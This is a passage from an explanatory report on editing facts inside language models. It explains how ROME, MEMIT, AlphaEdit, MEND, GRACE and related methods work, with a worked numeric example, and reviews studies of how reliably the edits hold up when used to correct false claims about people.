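The disturbance grows fastest when *d* moves in the direction *Cd*. At the best *d*, this direction has to line up with *k*∗, because otherwise ROME could shift *d* slightly, still satisfy the requirement and cause less disturbance. So *Cd* is some multiple of *k*∗, and *d* is the same multiple of *C*⁻¹*k*∗, where *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of *C*, the matrix that undoes multiplication by *C*. The requirement *d*ᵀ*k*∗ = *gⱼ* fixes the multiple at *gⱼ* divided by (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗. Stacking all the rows gives ROME's formula:

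*W*′ = *W* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The top of the fraction multiplies a column by a row, giving a matrix in which each entry is one number from the column times one number from the row. The bottom is a single number.

The formula is easier to understand through its effect on an arbitrary key *k*:

*W*′*k* = *Wk* + *share*(*k*) × (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)

*share*(*k*) = (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

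The edited key has a share of 1, so its value moves all the way to *v*∗. A key with a share of 0 keeps its old value. The value of every other key moves in the same direction as the edited key's value or in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the key's share. A matrix that can move values along only one line has rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

Because nobody can list all the keys a model has stored, Meng and colleagues estimate *C* by running a sample of Wikipedia text through the model and recording the keys it produces.

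### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what the formula does. Let *W* be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is *k*∗ = (1, 0), the new value is *v*∗ = (0, 1), and *C* has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

1. The old value is *Wk*∗ = (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).
2. The vector *C*⁻¹*k*∗ is (4/3, −2/3). Multiplying it by *C* gives back (1, 0), which confirms the result.
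3. The bottom of the fraction is (4/3 × 1) + (−2/3 × 0) = 4/3. Dividing the vector from step 2 by this number gives the row (1, −0.5).
4. Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by the row (1, −0.5) gives a change with rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5).
5. Adding the change to *W* gives *W*′, with rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

| Key | Share | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
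| (0.5, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The edit succeeds for *k*∗ and leaves the value of (0.5, 1) unchanged, but it has the unintended effect of changing the value of (0, 1). If (0, 1) were the key for Corrigan Foods, the layer would now return a different value for that company. Whether this alters the model's answer depends on what the later layers do with the new value.

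The stored keys explain the difference. A store that contained (0.5, 1) and roughly (0.87, 0) would have exactly this *C*. The second key is a shorter copy of *k*∗, so any successful edit must also change its value. ROME keeps the value of (0.5, 1) fixed but does not preserve the value of (0, 1), because that key was never in the store.

But *C* holds only totals, and different stores can have the same totals. The keys (1, 0.5) and roughly (0, 0.87) also produce this *C*. ROME would make the same edit to that store, but both values would move. In either case the squared movements add up to 1.5, the smallest total any exact edit could achieve. ROME limits the total damage but doesn't guarantee that a particular fact stays unchanged.

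Leaving *C* out of the formula makes the damage worse. The matrix would have rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which would keep (0, 1) fixed but move the value of (0.5, 1) to (0, 1.5). The squared movements in the first store would add up to 2. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) prints ROME's formula without *C*.

ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. It ties Lenz to the key for Halvorsen Lines, so the model may still fail to complete "Piotr Lenz is the chief executive of" correctly. Fixing that takes a second edit with Lenz as the subject. Meng and colleagues built ROME mainly to study how models store facts, and wrote that it was "not intended as a practical method for large-scale model training".

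### Making many edits at once

A developer with a thousand corrections could run ROME a thousand times, but each edit might disturb earlier ones. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which calculates a single change for the whole batch.

It places the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix *K*₁, and the new values as the columns of *M*₁. The gaps between the new values and what the layer currently gives are *R* = *M*₁ − *WK*₁. The change is

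Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where *C*₀ summarises the old keys, as *C* does in ROME, and *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ summarises the new ones in the same way. The developer can multiply *C*₀ by a larger or smaller weight. A large weight protects old facts more strongly and makes the new ones fit less exactly. A typical setting is 15,000.

ROME requires the edited key to give exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT allows a compromise between new and old facts. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, identify this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives. In the worked example, with *C*₀ equal to *C*, MEMIT would move the value of *k*∗ only four-sevenths of the way to the new one, to about (0.43, 0.57). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it usually has more room for an edit that barely affects the stored keys.

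MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first searches for a vector at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layer 3 then contributes a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. This works because each layer adds its output to the vector it received. Changing one layer alters the keys in the next, so MEMIT recalculates the keys before it changes each layer. Meng and colleagues used it to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J in one batch.

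### Protecting stored knowledge

MEMIT's compromise becomes a problem when a developer makes repeated corrections, because small disturbances build up. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent these disturbances entirely instead of balancing them against new facts.

In the worked example, the key (0.5, 1) kept its value because the row that ROME added, (1, −0.5), is at right angles to it: 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. AlphaEdit looks for rows that are at right angles to every key it wants to protect. The set of all such rows is the null space of the protected keys. AlphaEdit calculates a matrix *P*, called a projection, that removes from any proposed change the part outside the null space. For every protected key *k*, *Pk* = 0, and therefore

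(*W* + Δ*P*)*k* = *Wk* + Δ*Pk* = *Wk*

The protected value stays the same however large the change is. The full update resembles MEMIT's:

change = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

*K*ₚ contains the keys from earlier edits, which need protection too. *I* is the identity matrix, and it keeps the change small. *P* does not depend on the new facts, so the developer has to calculate it only once.

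There may not be enough room to protect every key. If the toy store had to protect both (0.5, 1) and (0, 1), the only row at right angles to both would be (0, 0), and AlphaEdit could not change anything. Real layers have the same problem on a larger scale. Fang and colleagues estimate the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the number of entries in a key. They therefore treat directions that the keys hardly use as free, which makes the protection approximate in practice, although the proof behind it is exact. The protection also seems to weaken as edits accumulate, since Suresh and Hariharan found that performance held up for 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000.

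The projection may not be what protects the model. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) examined *P* in an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model and found that it was almost the identity matrix, which removes nothing. AlphaEdit excluded only the few dozen directions in heaviest use. Switching the projection off barely affected how well the edits worked, but weakening the term that keeps the change small made performance collapse. A stricter projection protected other facts better but made more edits fail, because the excluded directions also carried information that the edits needed.

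Their own method, FisherEdit, drops the projection and puts a price on changing each weight. The price is

*λ* × (sum over all the weights of *F* × change²)

where *λ* sets the overall strength and *F* measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. Yang and colleagues estimate *F* from 1,000 exam questions before they start editing. FisherEdit can then make large changes to weights that matter little elsewhere and only small changes to the sensitive ones. They also describe CrispEdit, another 2026 method, which keeps the idea of forbidden directions but chooses them by their effect on the model's general abilities instead of by the stored keys.

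### Learning to produce edits

MEND, the method Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from ordinary fine-tuning. To fine-tune a model on one correction, a developer calculates the gradient, which is how much a small increase in each weight would change the model's error. The developer then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Training on a single example tends to overfit, so the model learns the exact question but gets rewordings wrong or changes its answers to unrelated questions.

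MEND trains small editor networks to turn the raw gradient into a better change. A gradient is normally too big for this. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million weights and therefore 100 million gradient entries. But for one token, the gradient is always a column times a row, *δu*ᵀ, where *u* is the input to the matrix and *δ* is the error signal at its output. These two vectors have only 20,000 entries between them. The editor takes them in, produces adjusted versions *δ*′ and *u*′, and changes the matrix to

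*W*′ = *W* − *α* *δ*′*u*′ᵀ

where *α* is a step size that MEND also learns. For a correction with several tokens, it adds up one such change for each.

The editor learns from practice edits. Each one includes a question with its new answer, a rewording of the question and an unrelated question. The editor changes the model using only the original question, and training then scores the result with

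*L* = *c* × *L*ₑ + *L*ₗₒ꜀

*L*ₑ is large if the edited model gives the new answer a low probability for the reworded question. *L*ₗₒ꜀ measures how much the model's predictions for the unrelated question shift, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. MEND's training therefore targets generalisation and locality directly, whereas ROME relies on a theory of where the model stores facts. Training the editor takes less than a day on a single graphics processor, even for a model with more than ten billion weights, and each edit afterwards is fast.

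The drawback is that the editor learns to correct one particular set of weights. Every edit changes those weights, and *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND gradually loses its ability to edit as a result. A later method, MALMEN, can edit thousands of facts at once, but a developer that releases a new model still has to train a new editor for it.

### Keeping edits in a separate memory

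Other methods avoid overwriting the model's weights. They store each correction separately and use it only for questions that seem to need it.

| Method | What it stores | When it uses a correction | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | The text of the correction | A classifier judges the question relevant | A second, smaller model |
| GRACE | A replacement vector for one layer | The question's vector is close to a stored one | The original model, using the replacement |
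| WISE | An edited copy of one matrix | The copy would change the layer's output a lot | The original model, using the copy |

SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) presented in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, is the easiest to picture. Its classifier compares a new question *x* with every stored correction and gives each one a relevance score between 0 and 1. Let *z* be the correction with the highest score, *β*. Then

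answer = original model's answer to *x*, if *β* < 0.5

answer = smaller model's answer to *x* given *z*, if *β* ≥ 0.5

SERAC works much like the classifier filters described earlier, except that users get a corrected answer instead of a refusal. It doesn't need access to the original model's weights, so one editor can serve several models. But the smaller model has to work out the consequences of each correction, and it may be worse at this than the model it replaces.

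GRACE, introduced by Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) in *Aging with GRACE*, attaches a codebook to one layer inside the original model. Each entry has a key (the vector that the wrongly answered question produced at that layer), a replacement vector that leads to the right answer, and a radius. If a later question's vector falls within the radius of a key, GRACE substitutes the replacement. A wider radius covers more rewordings but also catches more unrelated questions, the same trade-off as the threshold in a filter. When a new correction lands near an existing entry with the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. In one question-answering test, GRACE needed only 137 keys for 1,000 corrections.

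*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies *W* in one layer and edits the copy by further training. For each question, WISE calculates how far the edited copy would move the layer's output, and uses the copy only if that distance is above a threshold. In the worked example, if *W*′ were the edited copy, the output would move by about 1.41 for *k*∗, by 0 for (0.5, 1) and by about 0.71 for (0, 1). With a threshold of 1, only *k*∗ would use the copy, and the collateral change to (0, 1) would disappear. The distances in a real store don't separate as clearly, so WISE trains the copy to produce large movements for edited questions and small ones for unrelated questions.

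MEGA, a 2026 method from Cao and colleagues, also leaves the weights unchanged. They had found that much of a successful edit's effect passes through attention, so MEGA adjusts the vectors along that path in the middle and later layers while the model is running. A detector switches the adjustment on only when a question falls within the scope of an edit.

With SERAC or GRACE, a developer can see which corrections are active and delete one that turns out to be wrong, which is hard to do after thousands of changes to the same matrix. But the old claim is still in the original weights, so anyone who runs the model without the extra memory may get the old answer. noyb's objection that false material could remain inside the system would still apply.

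### Use in public products

Neither these papers nor the companies' known accounts of their corrections show that any major developer uses weight editing in a public product. The GRACE paper has co-authors from Microsoft Research and Sony AI, and the WISE paper has three from Alibaba, but this is weak evidence that those companies edit weights in their products. The two papers' experiments used research and open models such as T5, GPT-2 XL, Llama and Mistral.

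The companies' disclosures point to other methods, such as fine-tuning and blocking at OpenAI, and lines in system prompts at Anthropic. Google mentioned a revision "through machine learning" in the Munich case, but that phrase is too vague to identify a technique.

According to noyb, OpenAI could block Max Schrems's date of birth but not correct it. A date of birth fits the triple format, with one subject, one relation and one correct object, and ROME had been public for two years when noyb filed its complaint. This suggests that OpenAI did not then have a weight editor it trusted for this purpose, though it may have developed one since.

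The term "fine-tuning" is also somewhat ambiguous. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning restricted to a single layer, and a company that did something similar could reasonably tell a regulator that it had fine-tuned its model.

Outsiders with access to a model's weights could detect some edits. ROME's change has a recognisable mathematical form, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use that form to identify the edited layer. This could work for models whose weights anyone can download, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Patents, engineering blogs and former employees may provide better evidence about those models than research papers.

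A company might avoid the technique for practical reasons. Suresh and Hariharan note that editors such as ROME and AlphaEdit depend on details of a model's construction, including the names and arrangement of its matrices, so engineers may have to adapt them to each new design. An edit also disappears when the company replaces the model, unless someone repeats it or corrects the training data. Ye and colleagues write that edits generalise poorly to complex questions, which has severely limited the use of model editing in real deployments. They are more hopeful about recent chat models, which can sometimes reason from an edited fact to its consequences even with an old editing method.

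## How well weight edits hold up when tested

The papers that introduced the main editing methods reported typical success rates of around 96%. Later researchers tested the same methods and got much lower rates, partly because they scored the answers differently and partly because they asked different questions.

### How researchers score an edit

A chatbot computes each token of its answer partly from the tokens before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Many editing papers remove this risk with teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. The tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, then checks at each position whether the model would have predicted the next correct token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that this makes each prediction independent of the model's earlier ones.

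Take the hypothetical edit that makes Piotr Lenz the chief executive of Halvorsen Lines, and suppose that each name is one token. After a failed edit, the model still begins its answer with "Ruth" and continues with "Amadi", which is what a user would read. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Piotr" as the first name whatever the model predicted, and the model may well predict "Lenz" next. If *q* is the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ are the *t* tokens of the correct answer, the usual score is

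score = (number of positions *i* where the likeliest token after *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁ is *y*ᵢ) / *t*

so this failed edit scores 50%. The test also ends after *t* tokens, which hides anything the model would have added.

Even a model that nobody has edited can do well on this measure. Gu and colleagues collected 1,000 questions on which the answer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, differed from the one they planned to insert. Before any editing, the model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% when it had to write the exact answer itself. (Neither figure is zero, perhaps because the prompts differed from those used to select the questions.)

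In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the testing method affects the results. From 19,249 questions in three existing collections, they selected those that each of three open models got wrong, then corrected each error in a fresh copy of that model. They tested six editors, including ROME, MEMIT and MEND. To score the edits realistically, they put instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped on its own and had a second language model judge the answer. Average success was 38.9%, compared with 95.6% under the usual scoring. Success also fell on two older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions explain little of the drop.

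They then varied the scoring conditions on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds one more.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning of one layer | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
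| A judge instead of counting matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

For every method except GRACE, cutting the answer off at the right length hid more failures than teacher forcing, which the paper's abstract singles out. When the models could keep writing, some repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and others contradicted themselves, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". GRACE applies a correction only when a question's vector is close to a stored one, and it probably failed because the added instructions moved the vector out of range.

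The editing methods may not be the only cause of the runaway text. The Llama-3-8B in this experiment appears to be the base version, which wasn't trained for conversation and tends to keep writing even when unedited. A developer could suppress plain repetition fairly easily, but a false statement after a correct one is a real failure.

Answer length also helps explain why CounterFact gives more flattering results than the other benchmarks. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that about 98% of its answers are a single token with Llama's tokenizer. A one-token answer has no earlier part for the model to get wrong. In KAMEL, another collection of facts, only 16% of answers were that short. Edits there became less reliable as answers grew longer, which matters because the corrections people ask for after a publicised error are seldom one word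 long.

### Whether the belief has changed

An edit has changed a false belief only if the model gives the new claim in its answers, judges it true, prefers it to the old one and reasons from it. The usual scoring tests only whether the model gives the new claim.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models could handle the word "not". They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, with each of nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should put something else after "is not". They also inserted the sentence with "is not" and tested both versions. The table shows how often Llama gave the inserted answer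 after editing with MEMIT, on four sets of facts.

| Edit | Test | Multi-CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "is" | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| "is" | "is not" | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
| "is not" | "is not" | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
| "is not" | "is" | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone correcting an accusation. If a developer used one of these editors to insert the sentence "Arve Hjalmar Holmen is not a murderer", the model might become more likely to call him a murderer. This is plausible because the editors attach the new answer to the subject's name, which a model reading from left to right processes before it reaches "is not".

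Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine editors collapse entirely on all four datasets. This overstates their results, because on Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the inserted answer after "is not" less than 9% of the time with each of the nine editors. The main results also omit the unedited models, which may handle "is not" badly too. This omission matters less for the last row, since an unedited model would rarely name English as Darrieux's mother tongue.

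In a second test, the model had to label a statement of each edited fact as true or false. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but accepted the matching statement only 37.3% of the time. For AlphaEdit the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. The right response was always "true", so a model that called everything true would have scored 100%. This may explain a result on MQuAKE, where Qwen accepted 74.1% of the statements after edits with a method called EMMET but gave the new answer only 38.2% of the time. Adding false statements to the test would show whether Qwen was accepting statements regardless of their content.

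Gu and colleagues instead made the model choose between the old answer and the new one. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had said that someone called Aubert discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, but the discoverer was John Russell Hind. They inserted 1,000 corrections with each of three editors: AlphaEdit and two newer methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit.

| Model | Writes the exact new answer | Chooses the new answer over the old |
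|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

They call the gap between the two columns "surface compliance" and describe it as pervasive. The gap is large for RLEdit and UltraEdit. AlphaEdit largely passed, but it disturbed unrelated knowledge the most. The log probability of the model's original answers to unrelated questions moved by 6.3 on average with AlphaEdit, against 2.5 with UltraEdit, and the AlphaEdit-edited model's scores on general benchmarks declined as edits accumulated.

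AlphaEdit's corrections were also easy to undo with text. When the researchers supplied a passage supporting the old answer, the edited model chose the new one only about 6% of the time, compared with 14% for the unedited model. If a company corrected the weights of a chatbot with web search, the old claim could still return whenever the search found an outdated page.

### Successive edits

A company that edited its model after every publicised error would make each new edit on top of the earlier ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 edits in sequence, then testing them all with their realistic scoring. Fine-tuning one layer produced the new answer 40.5% of the time on average, while the other five methods averaged about 3%. ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but produced the new answer at most 2.2% of the time.

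MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in a single batch, although no method exceeded 30% for 1,000 edits in the batch experiments. But a company can't wait for a thousand complaints before it starts correcting errors. When the researchers gave MEMIT five batches of 20 edits, the success rate for the first batch dropped sharply as later batches were added, and each new batch worked less well than the one before.

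*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) used real changes in the world. Its benchmark, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 questions with answers, drawn from the differences between successive versions of the public database Wikidata from February to July 2024. The facts include the continent on which the city of Krasnodar lies and the doctoral adviser of the medieval mathematician Omar Khayyám. Before the updates, five open models with about seven or eight billion weights could not answer about 82% of the questions.

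ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate copy of one matrix, avoided a collapse, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates. A simple retrieval system did far better. It stored the questions and answers outside the model and supplied the two closest entries with each new question. Because it had stored the original questions, it answered them almost perfectly. It was 78.6% accurate on rewordings and 66.2% accurate on versions written in the voice of a character, such as a pirate or a detective. Retrieval at most doubled the time needed to answer.

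A company would need far fewer than half a million updates to fix errors that reach the press. A few hundred or a few thousand is a more relevant range, and there the newer editors do much better than ROME and MEMIT. *The Mirage of Model Editing* did not include AlphaEdit among its six methods. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, a judge accepted 84.4% of a model's answers after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, though the same judge accepted 34.0% of the unedited model's answers.

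Yang, Fu and colleagues compared FisherEdit, their method that penalizes changes to sensitive weights more heavily, with twelve other methods over 1,000 edits in batches of 100. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation to rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 33.8% | 36.5% | 68.2% |
| MEMIT | 48.0% | 47.6% | 52.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
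| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |

The researchers checked for general damage by measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. With FisherEdit, it rose from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000, an increase of less than 3%. FisherEdit's scores also stayed stable on six tests of skills such as programming and science, whereas AlphaEdit's fell noticeably on two of them.

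FisherEdit's 99.9% success rate can't be compared with the very low rates in *The Mirage of Model Editing* because it comes from a more lenient test. Yang, Fu and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, and they supplied the correct earlier tokens when they calculated the probabilities. A model could pass even if it gave a third answer a higher probability than either. The results are still useful for comparing methods, because all of them were tested the same way and ROME and MEMIT failed. Nobody appears to have tested FisherEdit by letting the model write freely and having a judge assess its answers.

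A company may also need to reverse an edit, for instance if a business has persuaded it to remove criticism that turns out to be fair. Gu and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts, replaced them with false alternatives and then inserted the original facts again. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the original facts 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the third. With RLEdit, the rate fell from 41.9% to 27.8%. A developer would therefore do better to restore a saved copy of the old weights than to reverse a mistaken edit with another edit, although this would also discard every edit made since the copy was saved.

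### Ripple effects

Changing one fact should change others that depend on it. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Ye and colleagues tested them with EVOKE, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, which has the advantage that a model can't already know the new answer. One edit moves the origins of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The model then has to name a famous food associated with the city he comes from, which takes two steps:

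1. Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia, which is the edited fact.
2. Philadelphia is known for cheesesteaks, which the model knew already.

In the traditional test, the model has to continue a text directly with "cheesesteaks", without writing down the first step. Edited models often do badly at this. After an edit with MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B gave the inserted answer (here, "Philadelphia") a higher probability than the correct one ("cheesesteaks") for 43.4% of the two-step questions, up from 6.3% before editing. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 28.6%.

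Storing corrections outside the model does not solve the problem either. In the experiment by Thede and colleagues, retrieval barely changed accuracy on two-step questions from its level before the updates. A question about Spike Hughes and food doesn't mention Philadelphia, so a search based on its wording has little chance of finding the second fact. Their system found both facts for only 10% of the questions. Even when it did, the models struggled to combine them.

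### Why one example can teach the wrong rule

Ye and colleagues argue that these failures have a mathematical cause. An edit tells the model what to answer to one question, and many different rules fit that answer. For Halvorsen Lines, three of them are:

| Question | Rule A: Lenz runs Halvorsen Lines | Rule B: answer "Lenz" to anything about Halvorsen Lines | Rule C: answer "Lenz" to anything about chief executives |
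|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Halvorsen Lines? | Lenz | Lenz | Lenz |
| When was Halvorsen Lines founded? | The year | Lenz | The year |
| Who is the chief executive of Corrigan Foods? | Same as before | Same as before | Lenz |

Only the first row is in the edit, so the developer can't determine from the edit alone which rule the model has learned. In statistical terms, the rule is not identifiable from the data. Let *p* be the distribution of text that the edited model is meant to reproduce, and *P* the distribution it actually produces. The goal of editing is to reduce the divergence between them, KL(*p* ‖ *P*), to zero. The divergence averages the difference between the two distributions over texts that occur in *p*. If a question *z* is not in the edit, then *p*(*z*) = 0, and the model's answers to *z* don't affect the divergence. Infinitely many models can therefore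 fit the edit perfectly and differ in their answers to everything else.

Something other than the edited example must determine which of these models the edit produces. It could be the starting weights, the choice of layer or the size of each step in the calculation. Researchers call such influences inductive biases.

The argument shows that a successful edit does not guarantee how a model will answer other questions, but it takes an experiment to find out which rule the model has learned. The same argument applies to any model that learns from a limited number of examples, and language models still answer many questions they have never seen. ROME and MEMIT are also designed to preserve the stored keys while fitting the edit, which should rule out some of the worst candidate rules.

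On EVOKE, MEMIT's edits look a lot like Rule B. When the researchers asked about the same subject but a different relation, such as Spike Hughes's profession, the inserted answer was more probable than the correct one in 70–75% of cases on three models, compared with 2–6% before editing. This is overfitting to the subject. The test compared only two candidate answers, so the models would not necessarily have answered "Philadelphia" that often. Rule C was much less of a problem. For a different subject and the same relation, the rate was 18–21%, five to eight points above the unedited models.

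The newest editing methods still have this fault. Yang, Fu and colleagues used one benchmark to test whether other facts about the edited subject survive. After 1,000 edits to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the correct answer still ranked above the inserted one in only 42% of these checks with FisherEdit and 33% with AlphaEdit.

Part of the trouble may be a poor engineering choice that later methods inherited. ROME and MEMIT search for the new value vector in large steps, which push it far outside the range the model normally produces. Ye and colleagues reduced MEMIT's step size from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. The vectors returned to the normal range, and the modified MEMIT beat MEMIT-LTI, a version with three extra constraints designed to prevent overfitting, on every measure. This also illustrates their mathematical argument, because both step sizes fitted the edits about equally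 well but led to different answers to other questions.

### Edited models in conversation

Ye and colleagues then asked edited models the same two-step questions in the way an ordinary user would, using the chat format the models are trained on and without telling them to reason step by step. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how well it used the new fact, and the researchers converted the averages to a 100-point scale.

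| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

ROME and MEMIT, both from 2022, did surprisingly well. The scores are averages, not success rates, but most replies from Qwen3.5-9B edited with ROME received either full marks (56.7%) or zero (24.2%). In one failure, a model edited with MEMIT began its reply with the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one. The researchers also had people score 100 replies, and their scores agreed closely with the judge's.

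This is because a chat model can split the question into steps. The edit changes what the model retrieves for "Where does Spike Hughes come from?" Once the model has written that he comes from Philadelphia, it only has to recall what the city is famous for, which is easy because Philadelphia is well known. Among correct replies from Qwen3.5-9B, 81.3% worked through the steps in this order after ROME edits, compared with 75% for the unedited model, so this seems to be its normal way of answering such questions. The traditional test prevents this by requiring the final answer immediately.

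Ye and colleagues also conclude that stronger models make better use of an edit, and the ROME and MEMIT scores do increase down the table. But they tested only four models, from three families. The smallest, with half a billion weights, scored 47.4 with MEMIT, only 13 points below a model eighteen times its size.

These results are a fairly good answer to the earlier criticism that edited facts have almost no ripple effects. That criticism depended heavily on a test that few users would recreate. The results also weaken the objection about runaway text. Replies from the three larger models scored between 77 and 91 out of 100 for fluency after ROME and MEMIT edits, although the unedited models scored 97 or more.

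Other criticisms remain. The researchers tested each edit separately, restoring the original model each time, so the results can't show whether reasoning still works after a thousand edits. They also did not repeat the tests with "is not" or with true and false statements in conversation. They did not ask the chat models about Spike Hughes's profession either, so it is unclear whether overfitting to the subject would affect what users read. Two-step questions are less likely to expose this problem, because the first step needs exactly the answer that was inserted. Asking Qwen3.5-9B all these questions in its chat format, after one edit and again after 1,000, would show how much of the criticism still applies to current models.

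The judge also did not check whether the rest of the reply was true. One edit moved Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland. When asked about the official languages of the station's country, the model correctly listed Switzerland's four, but it also invented a location for the station in the canton of Aargau. Another edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish work, to Tamil, and the model then described it as a "Tamil epic poem". Both edits were false. A true correction should cause fewer such inventions, because it would fit better with what the model learned in training.

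## Fine-tuning and retraining on a known error

Weight editors such as ROME are designed to change one fact and leave everything else unchanged. In ordinary training, the developer supplies more text and the training process adjusts whichever weights help the model predict it, without limiting the change to one fact. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it may fine-tune a model to correct an error about a person, and noyb wants OpenAI ordered to do this for Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

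A developer can train the model on examples of the failure or on synthetic documents, or train a new model on a far larger collection of text.

| | Examples of the failure | Synthetic documents | A new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Questions that led to the error, with good answers | Thousands of generated texts that treat the correct claim as true | Trillions of tokens of web pages, books and other text, up to a later cutoff |
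| What training optimises | The probability of the good answer, or a score for the model's own answers | The probability of every token in the texts | The probability of every token, then the quality of the answers |
| Typical time | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Months |
| How the error can return | Users ask in a way the examples didn't cover | Older training text outweighs the documents | The old false pages are still in the data |

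With examples of the failure, each training item consists of a question *q* and a good answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training lowers the loss

loss = −log *P*(*y*₁ given *q*) − log *P*(*y*₂ given *q*, *y*₁) − …

which is small when the model gives the good answer a high probability. The question's own tokens usually don't count. With documents, every token counts. A developer can also let the model write its own answers and reward the good ones, a method called reinforcement learning.

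### Training on examples of the failure

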